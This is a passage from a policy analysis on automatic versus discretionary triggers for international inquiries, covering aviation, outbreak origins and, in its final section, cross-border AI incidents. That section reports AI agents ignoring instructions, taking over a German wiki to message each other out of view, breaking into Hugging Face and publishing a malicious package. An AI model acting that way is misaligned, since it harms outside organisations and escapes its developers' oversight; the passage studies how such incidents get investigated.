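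The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative to take part. The investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Under the annex, the investigators' sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, and they are not to apportion blame.

This arrangement largely avoids the problem of host consent, because the host investigates. That works well when the host wants to know what happened. If the host is the suspect, the rule still guarantees an investigation, but the investigation may be poor. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran opened an inquiry as the rules required, while its officials denied for three days that a missile was involved. It did not have the flight recorders read until July. Its final report blamed an error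 by an air-defence crew, and Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as inadequate.

A host can also miss the deadlines without much consequence. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022 with 132 people on board, and three years later China had not published a final report.

A host country that doubts its own ability or credibility may hand the inquiry to another country. Ukraine did so in 2014, when it delegated the investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 to the Netherlands, home to most of the victims. Fighting kept Dutch investigators away from the wreckage for months, but they established that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down.

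A similar rule for outbreaks would oblige the host to investigate and give the affected countries seats on the team. Under such a rule, the Soviet Union would have had to hold an official inquiry into the Sverdlovsk outbreak with foreign representatives, who could at least have asked to see the patients' lungs. The trigger would be harder to define, though, because officials may take weeks to notice that an outbreak is unusual, while a crash happens at a known moment and is hard to mistake for anything else.

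### The debate after every veto

A newer automatic rule applies to Security Council vetoes. Under resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in April 2022, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. China and Russia triggered the first such debate on 26 May 2022 by vetoing new sanctions on North Korea, and the Assembly met on 8 June.

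The rule has worked as written, largely because its condition is easy to check. But it only starts a debate, so under the strict definition it is an alarm. The Assembly does not have to adopt anything afterwards, and permanent members have continued to use the veto.

The case of Ukraine's laboratories shows the rule's limits. The three votes against Russia's draft in November 2022 did not count as vetoes, because the draft would have failed without them, so no debate followed. An automatic rule covers only the cases that fit its wording, even when the others differ only by a technicality.

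### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show the danger of badly chosen conditions. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds that paid investors high interest. If an outbreak met certain criteria, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. An outside firm checked published figures against the criteria, so the Bank could not choose to pay early or refuse to pay.

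For a coronavirus, the criteria included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, a minimum number of deaths (including at least 20 in a second country), and continued growth in cases. Counted from 31 December 2019, the wait lasted until 24 March 2020. The pandemic met the last of the criteria at the end of March, after it had killed tens of thousands of people. The firm confirmed this in mid-April, and the Bank then divided about $196 million among 64 countries.

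The bonds had already failed to pay out for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The epidemic killed more than 2,200 people, but almost all of them died in one country, so it never met the requirement of 20 deaths in a second country. The Bank later dropped plans for another bond issue.

The bonds show that an objective formula can still trigger late. Investors needed strict criteria because they stood to lose money on a false alarm. Starting an investigation costs far less than paying out the bonds, particularly if nobody travels, so the trigger for an investigation can be looser and faster.

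### An invented rule, tried on three cases

A simple rule shows how an automatic trigger might work for biological events. It is invented for illustration, and nobody has proposed it:

> A desk assessment starts if WHO's Director-General has declared an international emergency and the outbreak's origin is still unexplained 30 days later.

In a *desk assessment*, a small team of scientists would work from published research, genetic sequences, satellite images and any information governments chose to supply. They would list the possible origins and the evidence that could distinguish between them. The host state could not block the assessment by refusing a visit, because nobody would travel.

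The rule still involves discretion, because the Director-General decides whether and when to declare an emergency. The declaration serves another purpose, but its timing would determine when a desk assessment starts. In the Ebola epidemic in the Congo, the Director-General declared an emergency almost a year after the outbreak began, so an assessment would have started very late.

The workload would be light. WHO declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, or about one every two years.

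| Case | Emergency | Origin after 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Declared on 30 January 2020 | Unexplained, though China had pointed to a market | Assessment starts on 29 February 2020 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Very unlikely, even under today's rules | Officially explained by contaminated meat | Nothing starts |
| Claims about Ukraine, 2022 | None, because there was no outbreak | Not applicable | Nothing starts |

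**COVID-19.** The assessment would have started 80 days before the World Health Assembly asked for work on the source of the virus, and 320 days before the international team landed in Wuhan. The scientists would already have had evidence to examine. In January, Chinese researchers had published the virus's genome and a description of 41 early patients, 27 of whom had been exposed to the Huanan market. The second of the two joint missions described in *SARS-CoV-2* had also just visited China.

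The most useful product in those first weeks might have been a list of evidence to preserve, such as stored blood samples, hospital records and the names of the market's animal suppliers. China could have ignored the list, but it would have received it before the search for an origin became a diplomatic quarrel, and other governments would have known what to ask for.

The word "unexplained" could have caused trouble, because by 29 February China could have argued that it had explained the origin. In late January Chinese officials had announced that they had found the virus in samples from the market, and said this suggested that it came from wild animals sold there. A better draft would count an origin as explained only when outside scientists could check the evidence, though someone would then have to judge whether they could check it.

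It might be simpler to drop the word "unexplained". As Koblentz explains, investigators rarely establish exactly when the first person was infected, and failing to do so doesn't necessarily mean anyone is hiding something. Most newly declared emergencies would still be unexplained after 30 days, so the test would filter out few of them and would mainly give the host state something to argue about.

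**Sverdlovsk.** The plant released the anthrax on 2 April 1979, and people went on dying for about six weeks. Reports reached the West that autumn, and the United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980. WHO had no power to declare an emergency of this kind in 1979, but the rule would probably fail for a similar outbreak today because the 30 days would never begin. The Director-General can declare an emergency only after finding a risk that the disease will spread to other countries. Anthrax very rarely passes between people, and the Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed in and around one city.

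A second obstacle would have been that Moscow had offered an explanation, contaminated meat, even though it was false. The hypothetical rule therefore misses the clearest known case of a government hiding the origin of an outbreak.

**Ukraine.** A rule triggered by an outbreak could not apply to an accusation of developing weapons. Such a rule would have spared Ukraine an inquiry based on weak evidence, but it would also spare a country that has a secret weapons programme, as long as nothing escaped.

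For accidents like Sverdlovsk, a better trigger might be the appearance of a disease that is suspicious in itself, however likely it is to spread. Smallpox is the best example because it no longer exists in nature. Koblentz notes that its last known cases, in 1978, came from a laboratory exposure. One confirmed case today would be a very clear trigger. It would almost certainly have a human cause, and governments must already report any case to WHO.

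An automatic trigger is harder to write for anthrax, because animals carry it in many countries and people regularly catch it from them. The suspicious sign is a cluster of inhalation cases, since anthrax from infected meat normally attacks the gut, and a rule could use such a cluster as its trigger. But in 1979 Soviet officials reported intestinal anthrax, and the evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores was in tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden. The trigger would have been met without anyone outside the country knowing.

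## Automatic triggers or political discretion: the arguments

No government has used an automatic trigger for a biological event, so there is no record to compare with that of political discretion. Both sides have to argue from past inquiries, how governments behave when reporting an outbreak harms their interests, and arithmetic.

### The case for starting automatically

1. Evidence about a biological event decays within days or weeks.
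2. Governments take longer than that to decide on an inquiry.
3. Asking for an inquiry amounts to an accusation, so governments with good reasons to ask stay silent.
4. When somebody has to decide, powerful states can press for a refusal.
5. Therefore, the start of an inquiry should not depend on a decision.

Some evidence lasts longer than other evidence. A swab from a market stall may be useless within days, but antibodies last for months. According to Dhawan and colleagues, blood tests in May 2004 showed that two students at a Beijing virology institute had caught SARS in February, though the first official reports had left them out. A more serious objection to automatic triggers is that the evidence that spoils fastest is at the site, which investigators can't enter without the host government's consent, even if the investigation starts automatically. Still, investigators can ask the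 government to preserve evidence, and it will have more to explain if it destroys that evidence after being asked.

Political decisions can be quick. In 2013 the Secretary-General took one day to decide on an investigation in Syria, but Syria had asked for it. When no government wants to ask, months may pass before there is a request to decide on, as happened with COVID-19. An automatic trigger would remove that wait, but negotiations over access would still follow.

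The point about accusations has some support. NTI thinks states have never used the Secretary-General's mechanism for a biological case partly because the political bar to making such a serious allegation is so high. But the host state might feel accused however the inquiry starts. China objected to laboratory audits in 2021 even though WHO had proposed them. A formula designed to detect signs of a laboratory leak might cause even more offence, because its result would look like a finding that a leak had happened. That would depend on how often the formula also flagged natural outbreaks.

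Powerful states could also escape an automatic trigger by refusing entry, staying out of the agreement, or insisting on a threshold that their own laboratories would never meet. Once they had joined, however, they could not stop the inquiry from opening and reporting which records they had withheld. This would be useful, but much less useful than a site visit.

Even if all four premises are true, it does not quite follow that investigations should start automatically. The premises show that the start of an investigation should not depend on a government with a stake in the findings. An independent official who could act quickly, without waiting for an accusation, would also satisfy them. Supporters of automatic triggers need a further premise, that no such official would be independent enough. The main evidence against that premise is that Pérez de Cuéllar defied both superpowers over Iraq's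 chemical attacks.

### The case for letting somebody decide

1. A threshold set in advance misses important events and fires on ordinary ones.
2. It takes judgement to tell whether the facts of an outbreak are suspicious.
3. Inquiries cost money and trust.
4. A state that expects an inquiry may hide the outbreak.
5. Therefore, somebody should decide case by case.

Thresholds sometimes fail, as the World Bank's pandemic bonds showed. NTI expects every new outbreak to bring "unanticipated novelty", so it wants its proposed mechanism to be flexible and free of rigid procedures. Missed events are a weak objection to an automatic trigger, because officials could still open an inquiry if the trigger failed. False alarms are a stronger objection, because officials could not cancel an inquiry that started automatically. Officials also make mistakes, and theirs are harder to see because nobody keeps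 a list of the outbreaks that health agencies wrongly assumed were natural.

There is also a real need for judgement. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the virus matched a 1963 strain that laboratories were using to make diagnostic materials, so many investigators concluded that it had escaped from a laboratory. Between 2000 and 2003 a genetically identical virus caused new outbreaks away from any laboratory that worked with it, and the scientists who had suggested an escape reconsidered.

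Scoring tools still require judgement. The best-known, the Grunow–Finke tool, adds up points for features of an outbreak. According to *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics*, the assessment includes a political, military and social analysis of the crisis zone, which officials cannot do by counting. Other tools leave out accidents. *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* rejects two methods because they can only tell natural outbreaks from deliberate ones.

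However, deciding that an outbreak deserves investigating takes much less judgement than deciding where it came from. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on English farms near a vaccine plant. The virus was a strain isolated in 1967 that no longer circulated anywhere, but the plant was growing it in batches of thousands of litres. A simple trigger, such as the appearance of a strain that nobody had found in nature for 20 years, would have fired in 2007 and probably in 1995. An inquiry would have been justified both times, even though the origin of one of the two outbreaks is still in doubt.

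Lost trust may matter more than the expense. NTI notes that WHO needs openness from its member states to do its health work, and that taking on security questions could make this much harder. The burden would also fall unevenly. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* examined 347 outbreaks announced by WHO, of which 54% were in Africa and 7% in Europe. If a trigger misfired for the same share of outbreaks in every region, African countries would receive more than half of the unnecessary inquiries. Giving the work to another body would protect WHO's relationships but would not change where the inquiries took place.

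### How many inquiries would be false alarms

The following figures are invented. Suppose there are 200 outbreaks a year, one of which is not natural. A trigger catches 90% of non-natural outbreaks and fires wrongly on 5% of the rest. In an average year it would start:

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 inquiries into non-natural outbreaks
- 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 inquiries into natural outbreaks

That makes about 11 inquiries a year, about one in twelve of which involves an outbreak with a non-natural cause. The trigger correctly excludes 95% of natural outbreaks, but most of its inquiries are still false alarms because natural outbreaks are so much more common than non-natural ones.

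Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Change | Inquiries a year | Share with a non-natural cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 1 in 12 |
| Fires wrongly on 1% | 2.9 | 1 in 3 |
| Fires wrongly on 10% | 20.8 | 1 in 23 |
| Catches only 50% | 10.5 | 1 in 21 |
| One non-natural outbreak in ten years | 10.1 | 1 in 112 |

The workload depends almost entirely on how often the trigger fires wrongly. Catching more of the non-natural outbreaks hardly affects it.

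Real data give only rough support for the invented figures. Dhawan and colleagues count 56 leaks into the community since 1901, or slightly fewer than one every two years, though many others must have gone unreported. The total of 200 depends on which outbreaks are counted. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* found 109 new outbreak notices from WHO from 2010 to 2014, or about 22 a year. A trigger limited to those notices would start only about one false alarm a year. But it would miss any outbreak that WHO had not announced, and a government hiding an accident would try to keep WHO from learning enough to announce it.

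The most important figure, the false-alarm rate, is unknown. Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019), in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance*, tested the original tool on eight unnatural outbreaks and three natural ones, and it recognised only 38% of the unnatural ones. They then tried 238 versions with different criteria and weights until they found one that classified all eleven correctly. This version also classified two further outbreaks correctly.

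The 100% score is much weaker evidence than it seems, because with so many versions and so few outbreaks, one version was likely to fit well by luck. Three natural outbreaks are also far too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. A tool that wrongly flagged half of all natural outbreaks would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. The revised tool also has a new criterion, "special insights", which seems to depend on judgement.

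The modified tool has since given COVID-19 a score consistent with a laboratory accident, while WHO's scientific advisers found that most of the available evidence favours an animal source. Dhawan and colleagues warn that such tools rely on incomplete data and cannot replace direct evidence. The score would be a reasonable basis for opening an inquiry into COVID-19, though not for reaching a conclusion.

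False alarms also have a use. If eleven out of twelve inquiries concern natural outbreaks, opening one is only weak evidence of the host state's guilt, and its government can admit investigators with less embarrassment. If a better trigger meant that one in three inquiries concerned an event that was not natural, each inquiry would look more like an accusation. Supporters of automatic triggers therefore cannot easily promise that inquiries will be both well targeted and free of stigma. An inquiry into a natural outbreak may also find the animal source.

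### Whether governments would hide outbreaks

Reporting an outbreak can already be expensive. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, and estimates put the cost to the world economy at $40 billion, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Neighbouring countries can suffer too. Tourism fell across Africa after the West African Ebola epidemic.

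Governments have tried to manage this problem since their first international sanitary conference, in 1851. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the resulting bargain, in which countries report outbreaks early and, in return, others limit the restrictions they impose. An automatic inquiry would give countries another reason not to report, and the bargain includes nothing to offset it.

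The best evidence that such penalties change behaviour comes from meningitis in Africa. After a 1987 outbreak during the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. Many could not afford the vaccine, and countries that reported meningitis risked closer checks on their citizens. In 1996 an international scheme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, which gave them a reason to report.

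*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each change. Under the Saudi requirement, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting any cases each year. After the vaccine scheme began, about 6% more countries reported each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes.

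The drop was largest outside the "meningitis belt", the countries where the disease is most common. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that reported no cases, but a country with only occasional outbreaks could hide one more easily. This suggests that the objection that countries will hide outbreaks is strongest for events like the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, which stayed in one area, and weakest for a disease that spreads to other countries, where others can detect it.

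The drop the study found is smaller and less certain with measles as the control, and WHO improved its reporting methods at about the same time as the vaccine scheme began. The study acknowledges that such data cannot prove causation. Other research is consistent with its findings, though. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found that governments' unwillingness to report, and not just their inability, caused delays. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found an association between delays and countries' levels of civil liberties and human development.

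Often it is a local official who holds back the report. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists who worked in 19 countries and territories:

| Barrier to reporting | Respondents who said it had a high impact |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | 28 |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 24 |
| Fear of media exposure | 23 |
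| Pressure not to report | 22 |
| Fear of economic damage | 20 |

One respondent had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town that did not want to declare it. Another described a province that blocked a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because the head of the provincial hospital would have been in trouble. The respondents were volunteers, so their answers may not be typical. But even if a national government accepted automatic inquiries in good faith, officials could still hide outbreaks from it.

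None of this research measured the effect of an inquiry into origins, which could be a weaker or a stronger deterrent to reporting than a travel ban. Even a small effect could matter. If the prospect of an inquiry made governments delay reporting one natural outbreak in 50 (another invented figure), about four of the 199 natural outbreaks each year would be reported late. In exchange, the trigger would open an average of 0.9 inquiries a year into a non-natural outbreak. If one of the four were the start of a pandemic, the trigger would have done more harm than good.

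Supporters of automatic triggers can reasonably reply that hiding an outbreak has become harder. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that WHO's access to sources outside government has reduced the incentive to conceal outbreaks, as SARS demonstrated. A rule could strengthen this effect by making late reporting a trigger in its own right, so that a government that reported promptly might avoid an inquiry.

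The other is to attach a reward to the inquiry, such as laboratory help, vaccines or compensation for lost trade. The meningitis scheme suggests this can work. In the Asia-Pacific survey, 25 respondents expected a high impact from rewarding people who report, and only 11 from punishing those who do not. But Dhawan and colleagues attribute better reporting of animal diseases partly to strict rules, under which late reports can bring immediate trade bans and fines. A reward would help most when a poor country has a natural outbreak, and is unlikely to persuade a government that is hiding a weapons programme.

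### Who controls the data

A laboratory worker's death in Siberia in autumn 2026 showed how much a trigger would depend on the host state. The worker, from the Irkutsk Antiplague Research Institute, was hospitalised with severe pneumonia on 29 September and died on 2 October. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) records that WHO learned of the death from media reports of suspected pneumonic plague caught in the laboratory, and asked Russia to verify them. Russia confirmed the death but denied any laboratory incident, and told WHO that the patient and all contacts had tested negative for the dangerous pathogens covered by the tests.

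*Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (Patnaik, 2026) reported a second case in another employee and about 200 contacts in quarantine, and quoted WHO on "conflicting reports". In its own notice, WHO relayed Russia's statement that there were no further linked cases of severe pneumonia. *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reported that Russia's health watchdog saw no epidemic risk, while WHO and the United States pressed for more openness. WHO found no evidence of continuing spread, but it based this finding on information from Russia.

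Russia may well have told the truth. But a trigger that required a confirmed case of plague would not have fired whether or not it did, because Russian laboratories did the testing. A better condition would be that someone who works at an institute that holds dangerous pathogens has died of unexplained pneumonia. Russia had confirmed every fact needed to meet that condition, and WHO still listed the missing diagnosis as a key uncertainty. However, a government that knew of such a rule and had something to hide could report an ordinary bacterial pneumonia instead.

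Governments can also avoid meeting a threshold by testing fewer people, attributing deaths to an existing illness, or changing dates. After the Sverdlovsk leak, Soviet officials gave a false start date for the outbreak, altered the medical records of early cases and issued false death reports to families, according to Dhawan and colleagues. Any rule that counted cases or days would have relied on these falsified records.

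Using data from outside the host state creates the opposite problem, because a hostile government could plant newspaper stories or social media posts to set off an inquiry. Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine show that a state can keep up such a campaign for years. A rule could require two kinds of evidence that no single government controls, such as a news report and an infected traveller whom a foreign hospital has tested. That would work for contagious diseases but rarely for anthrax, which seldom spreads between people.

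Earlier detection would help only partly. WHO (2026) has set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours. If countries met this goal, the data needed to trigger an investigation would exist sooner, but much of it would still belong to the governments that an inquiry might embarrass.

### Mixed designs

An automatic trigger need not start a full investigation, and an official with discretion need not be free to refuse in silence. Three designs combine the two approaches:

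| Design | Objections it meets | Objections it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic desk review, then a discretionary field mission | Slow starts, the need for an accusation, most of the cost of false alarms | Pressure on whoever decides on the mission; false data from the host state |
| Duty to give reasons for refusing | Quiet refusals; the need for judgement | Cases that nobody reports; slow decisions |
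| Several independent parties able to start an inquiry | Dependence on one official; the need for a government to make an accusation | More false alarms; a stronger motive to hide outbreaks |

**A desk review could come before any field mission.** In the invented example, the trigger would start about 11 desk reviews a year. If the reviewers recommended a mission for 90% of the non-natural outbreaks they examined and 10% of the natural ones, there would be about 1.8 missions a year, nearly half of them to non-natural outbreaks. The system would miss 19% of non-natural outbreaks, compared with 10% for the trigger alone, because the reviewers would reject some that the trigger had caught.

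The review need not delay the mission much, because a field team takes weeks to prepare anyway and planners could start during the review. The weak point is the decision between the review and the mission. If going ahead required nine votes in the Security Council, the design would restore the obstacle that an automatic start was meant to avoid. Letting the mission proceed unless governments voted to stop it would suit the design better, because the published review would give them some evidence to consider before they voted.

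The United Nations' 1989 guidelines already require a Secretary-General who finds the evidence doubtful to explain why, but only to the state that made the report. Requiring him to publish his reasons in every case would be a small change. Under pressure, he could still write that the evidence was insufficient. But others could compare his decisions, and he would have trouble explaining why he had rejected a strong report about a powerful state after accepting a weaker one about a small state. In some cases he would have to leave out intelligence that a government had supplied in confidence, which would make it easier for him to avoid scrutiny.

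This design does nothing unless a state reports an event, and no state has reported a biological event under the mechanism since it began. It would therefore work best alongside an automatic desk review, which would give the official something to accept or refuse.

The Secretary-General, WHO's Director-General and a standing panel of scientists could each have the power to open an inquiry. A government that wanted to prevent one would then have to put pressure on all three. NTI's proposal instead leaves the decision to the Secretary-General alone.

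Letting more actors start an inquiry leads to more false alarms. If each of the three caught 90% of non-natural outbreaks and misfired on 5% of natural ones, and their errors were unrelated, together they would start about 29 inquiries a year and miss almost no non-natural outbreaks. If two of the three had to agree, they would start about 2.4 inquiries a year, 40% of them into outbreaks with a non-natural cause, and would still catch 97% of non-natural outbreaks. These results are too good to expect in practice because all three would depend largely on the same information from the host state, so a false medical record that misled one would probably mislead the others.

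## How the rules would apply to AI incidents that cross borders

Most of the evidence about an outbreak is in one country, but investigators of an AI incident may need evidence from up to three: where the developer is based, where the data centre that ran the model is located, and where the harm occurred. An AI incident crosses a border if these are not all the same country.

That is broad enough to include a student in Peru who uses an American chatbot to cheat in an exam. An international inquiry makes sense only when the harm is serious, or when a model did something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Several incidents of the second kind came to light in 2026. They involved *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

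### Which incidents of 2026 crossed a border

The clearest case involves DseWiki, a German website for programmers that lets its users edit the pages. In May, thousands of agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of the site, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The agents used it to send each other messages, and Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports that they made more than 15,000 edits.

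In July, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether this incident crossed a border, because Hugging Face is American but has French founders and an office in Paris. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI whether the breach had affected any organisations in the European Union, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

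In September, Anthropic, another American developer, published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It notified everyone affected, but its summary does not list their countries. In one incident, the model published a malicious package in a software library used by programmers worldwide, and 15 systems installed it. Some of those systems may well have been abroad.

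A separate Claude incident probably crossed a border too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. The institute was running the model, which an American company had built.

### Who investigated, and who let them in

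OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company noticed only well after the attack had ended and the FBI knew of it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and was told that Hugging Face already had.

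Eight days after the announcement, three outside investigators arrived at OpenAI, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They had seven questions to answer. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but they found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

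The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not pursue either matter. China similarly shaped the COVID-19 origin study by negotiating its terms before the team arrived.

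METR said it worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that this worry affected its judgement during editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. That seems a fair criticism of the arrangement, but too harsh on the findings, which embarrassed the company.

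Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It gives investigators transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs. It found the fourth, from January, while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR began its work.

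Prosecutors do not need an invitation to act. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after a group of states wrote to the company demanding transparency. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges OpenAI misled and endangered the public, and that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

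| Inquiry | Who started it | Whose permission it needed |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | OpenAI, by asking them | OpenAI's |
| METR on the Claude incidents | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic's |
| Alabama's investigation | State attorney general | Nobody's |
| California's lawsuit | State attorney general | Nobody's to sue, a judge's to impose changes |
| European Commission's questions | The Commission | Nobody's |
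| Discovery of the German wiki incident | Two outside researchers | Nobody's |

The researchers in the last row, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the wiki edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They could do this because the agents had left their messages in public. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the Claude incidents that way, since most of the evidence was in the company's own files.

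### What a regulator can compel

The European Commission is the nearest thing to an international investigator of AI incidents. It acts for 27 countries, and no member government can veto a request for documents. Its AI Office has had enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

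The Office still has wide discretion. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Under Article 90 of the Act, a panel of independent scientists may send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, but the Office then decides whether to investigate. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the summer's cases because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews. In early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January.

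The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during internal testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. The Act might also apply because its exemption for work on unreleased models does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though it is unclear whether that includes a test that reaches the real internet by mistake.

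The Commission's powers also depend on the EU market, since a fine is little threat to a developer that sells nothing there. Countries outside the EU are in a weaker position. A foreign prosecutor who wants records from a company in California normally has to ask the US government for them, and a 2013 review for President Obama found that such requests took about ten months on average.

The Budapest Convention of 2001, a treaty on cybercrime, deals with part of this delay. It lets a government ask another party to have computer data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while it prepares a full request. But the convention is about crime, and it may not be a crime when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without anyone's instruction, because most hacking offences require a person who meant to do it.

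### What developers must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

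| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

A developer can therefore keep its deadline from starting by not looking for incidents. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether it met the deadline. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German wiki, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

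California's law is narrower. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. One category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in fits any of these definitions.

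As with the notification duty in the International Health Regulations, a report under either law does not oblige anyone to investigate. Unlike the Regulations, neither law sends the report to an international body. If an American model disabled a hospital in Kenya, neither law would require anyone to tell Kenya.

### International bodies

No international body appears to have a mandate specifically for investigating AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, catalogues them. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) classes the event as an incident and includes an AI-written summary, with a warning not to treat the summary as the OECD's official view. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel's task is to assess existing research.

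China is setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which President Xi Jinping has promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Such a body could one day send experts to a member that asked for them, but it would have more trouble getting access to an American company.

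The UN Security Council is an exception, because its general power to investigate sources of international friction covers a disabled hospital as well as an outbreak. It has never used that power for an AI incident.

### One incident and three states

Suppose a company in state A develops an AI agent, a customer runs it in a data centre in state B, and it disables the patient records and laboratories of twelve hospitals in state C. State C wants to know whether the agent malfunctioned, the customer told it to attack, or state A's government was responsible.

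State C must first discover that A and B are involved. This may take a while, since even OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Once C knows, its chances of getting an investigation depend on which rule applies.

The Secretary-General's mechanism does not cover AI incidents, but the General Assembly could ask him to investigate them too, without a Security Council vote. State C would then report the event to him, and he would decide whether to investigate. If he agreed, his team could visit C's hospitals, but A, B and the company could each refuse to cooperate.

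State C could already take the incident to the Security Council, which would vote on whether to approve an investigation. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so A would probably be a permanent member with a veto. In theory, the obligatory abstention rule might stop A from using its veto, but A's allies could still use theirs. If the Council acted under Chapter VII, A and B would have to open the records, and A would have to make its company comply.

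**The invitation rule**, which governs WHO's visits, is much less useful here than in an outbreak. State C can at once invite investigators to examine its computers, where they could learn what happened to the hospitals. But the agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning are in A or B, and C cannot invite investigators there.

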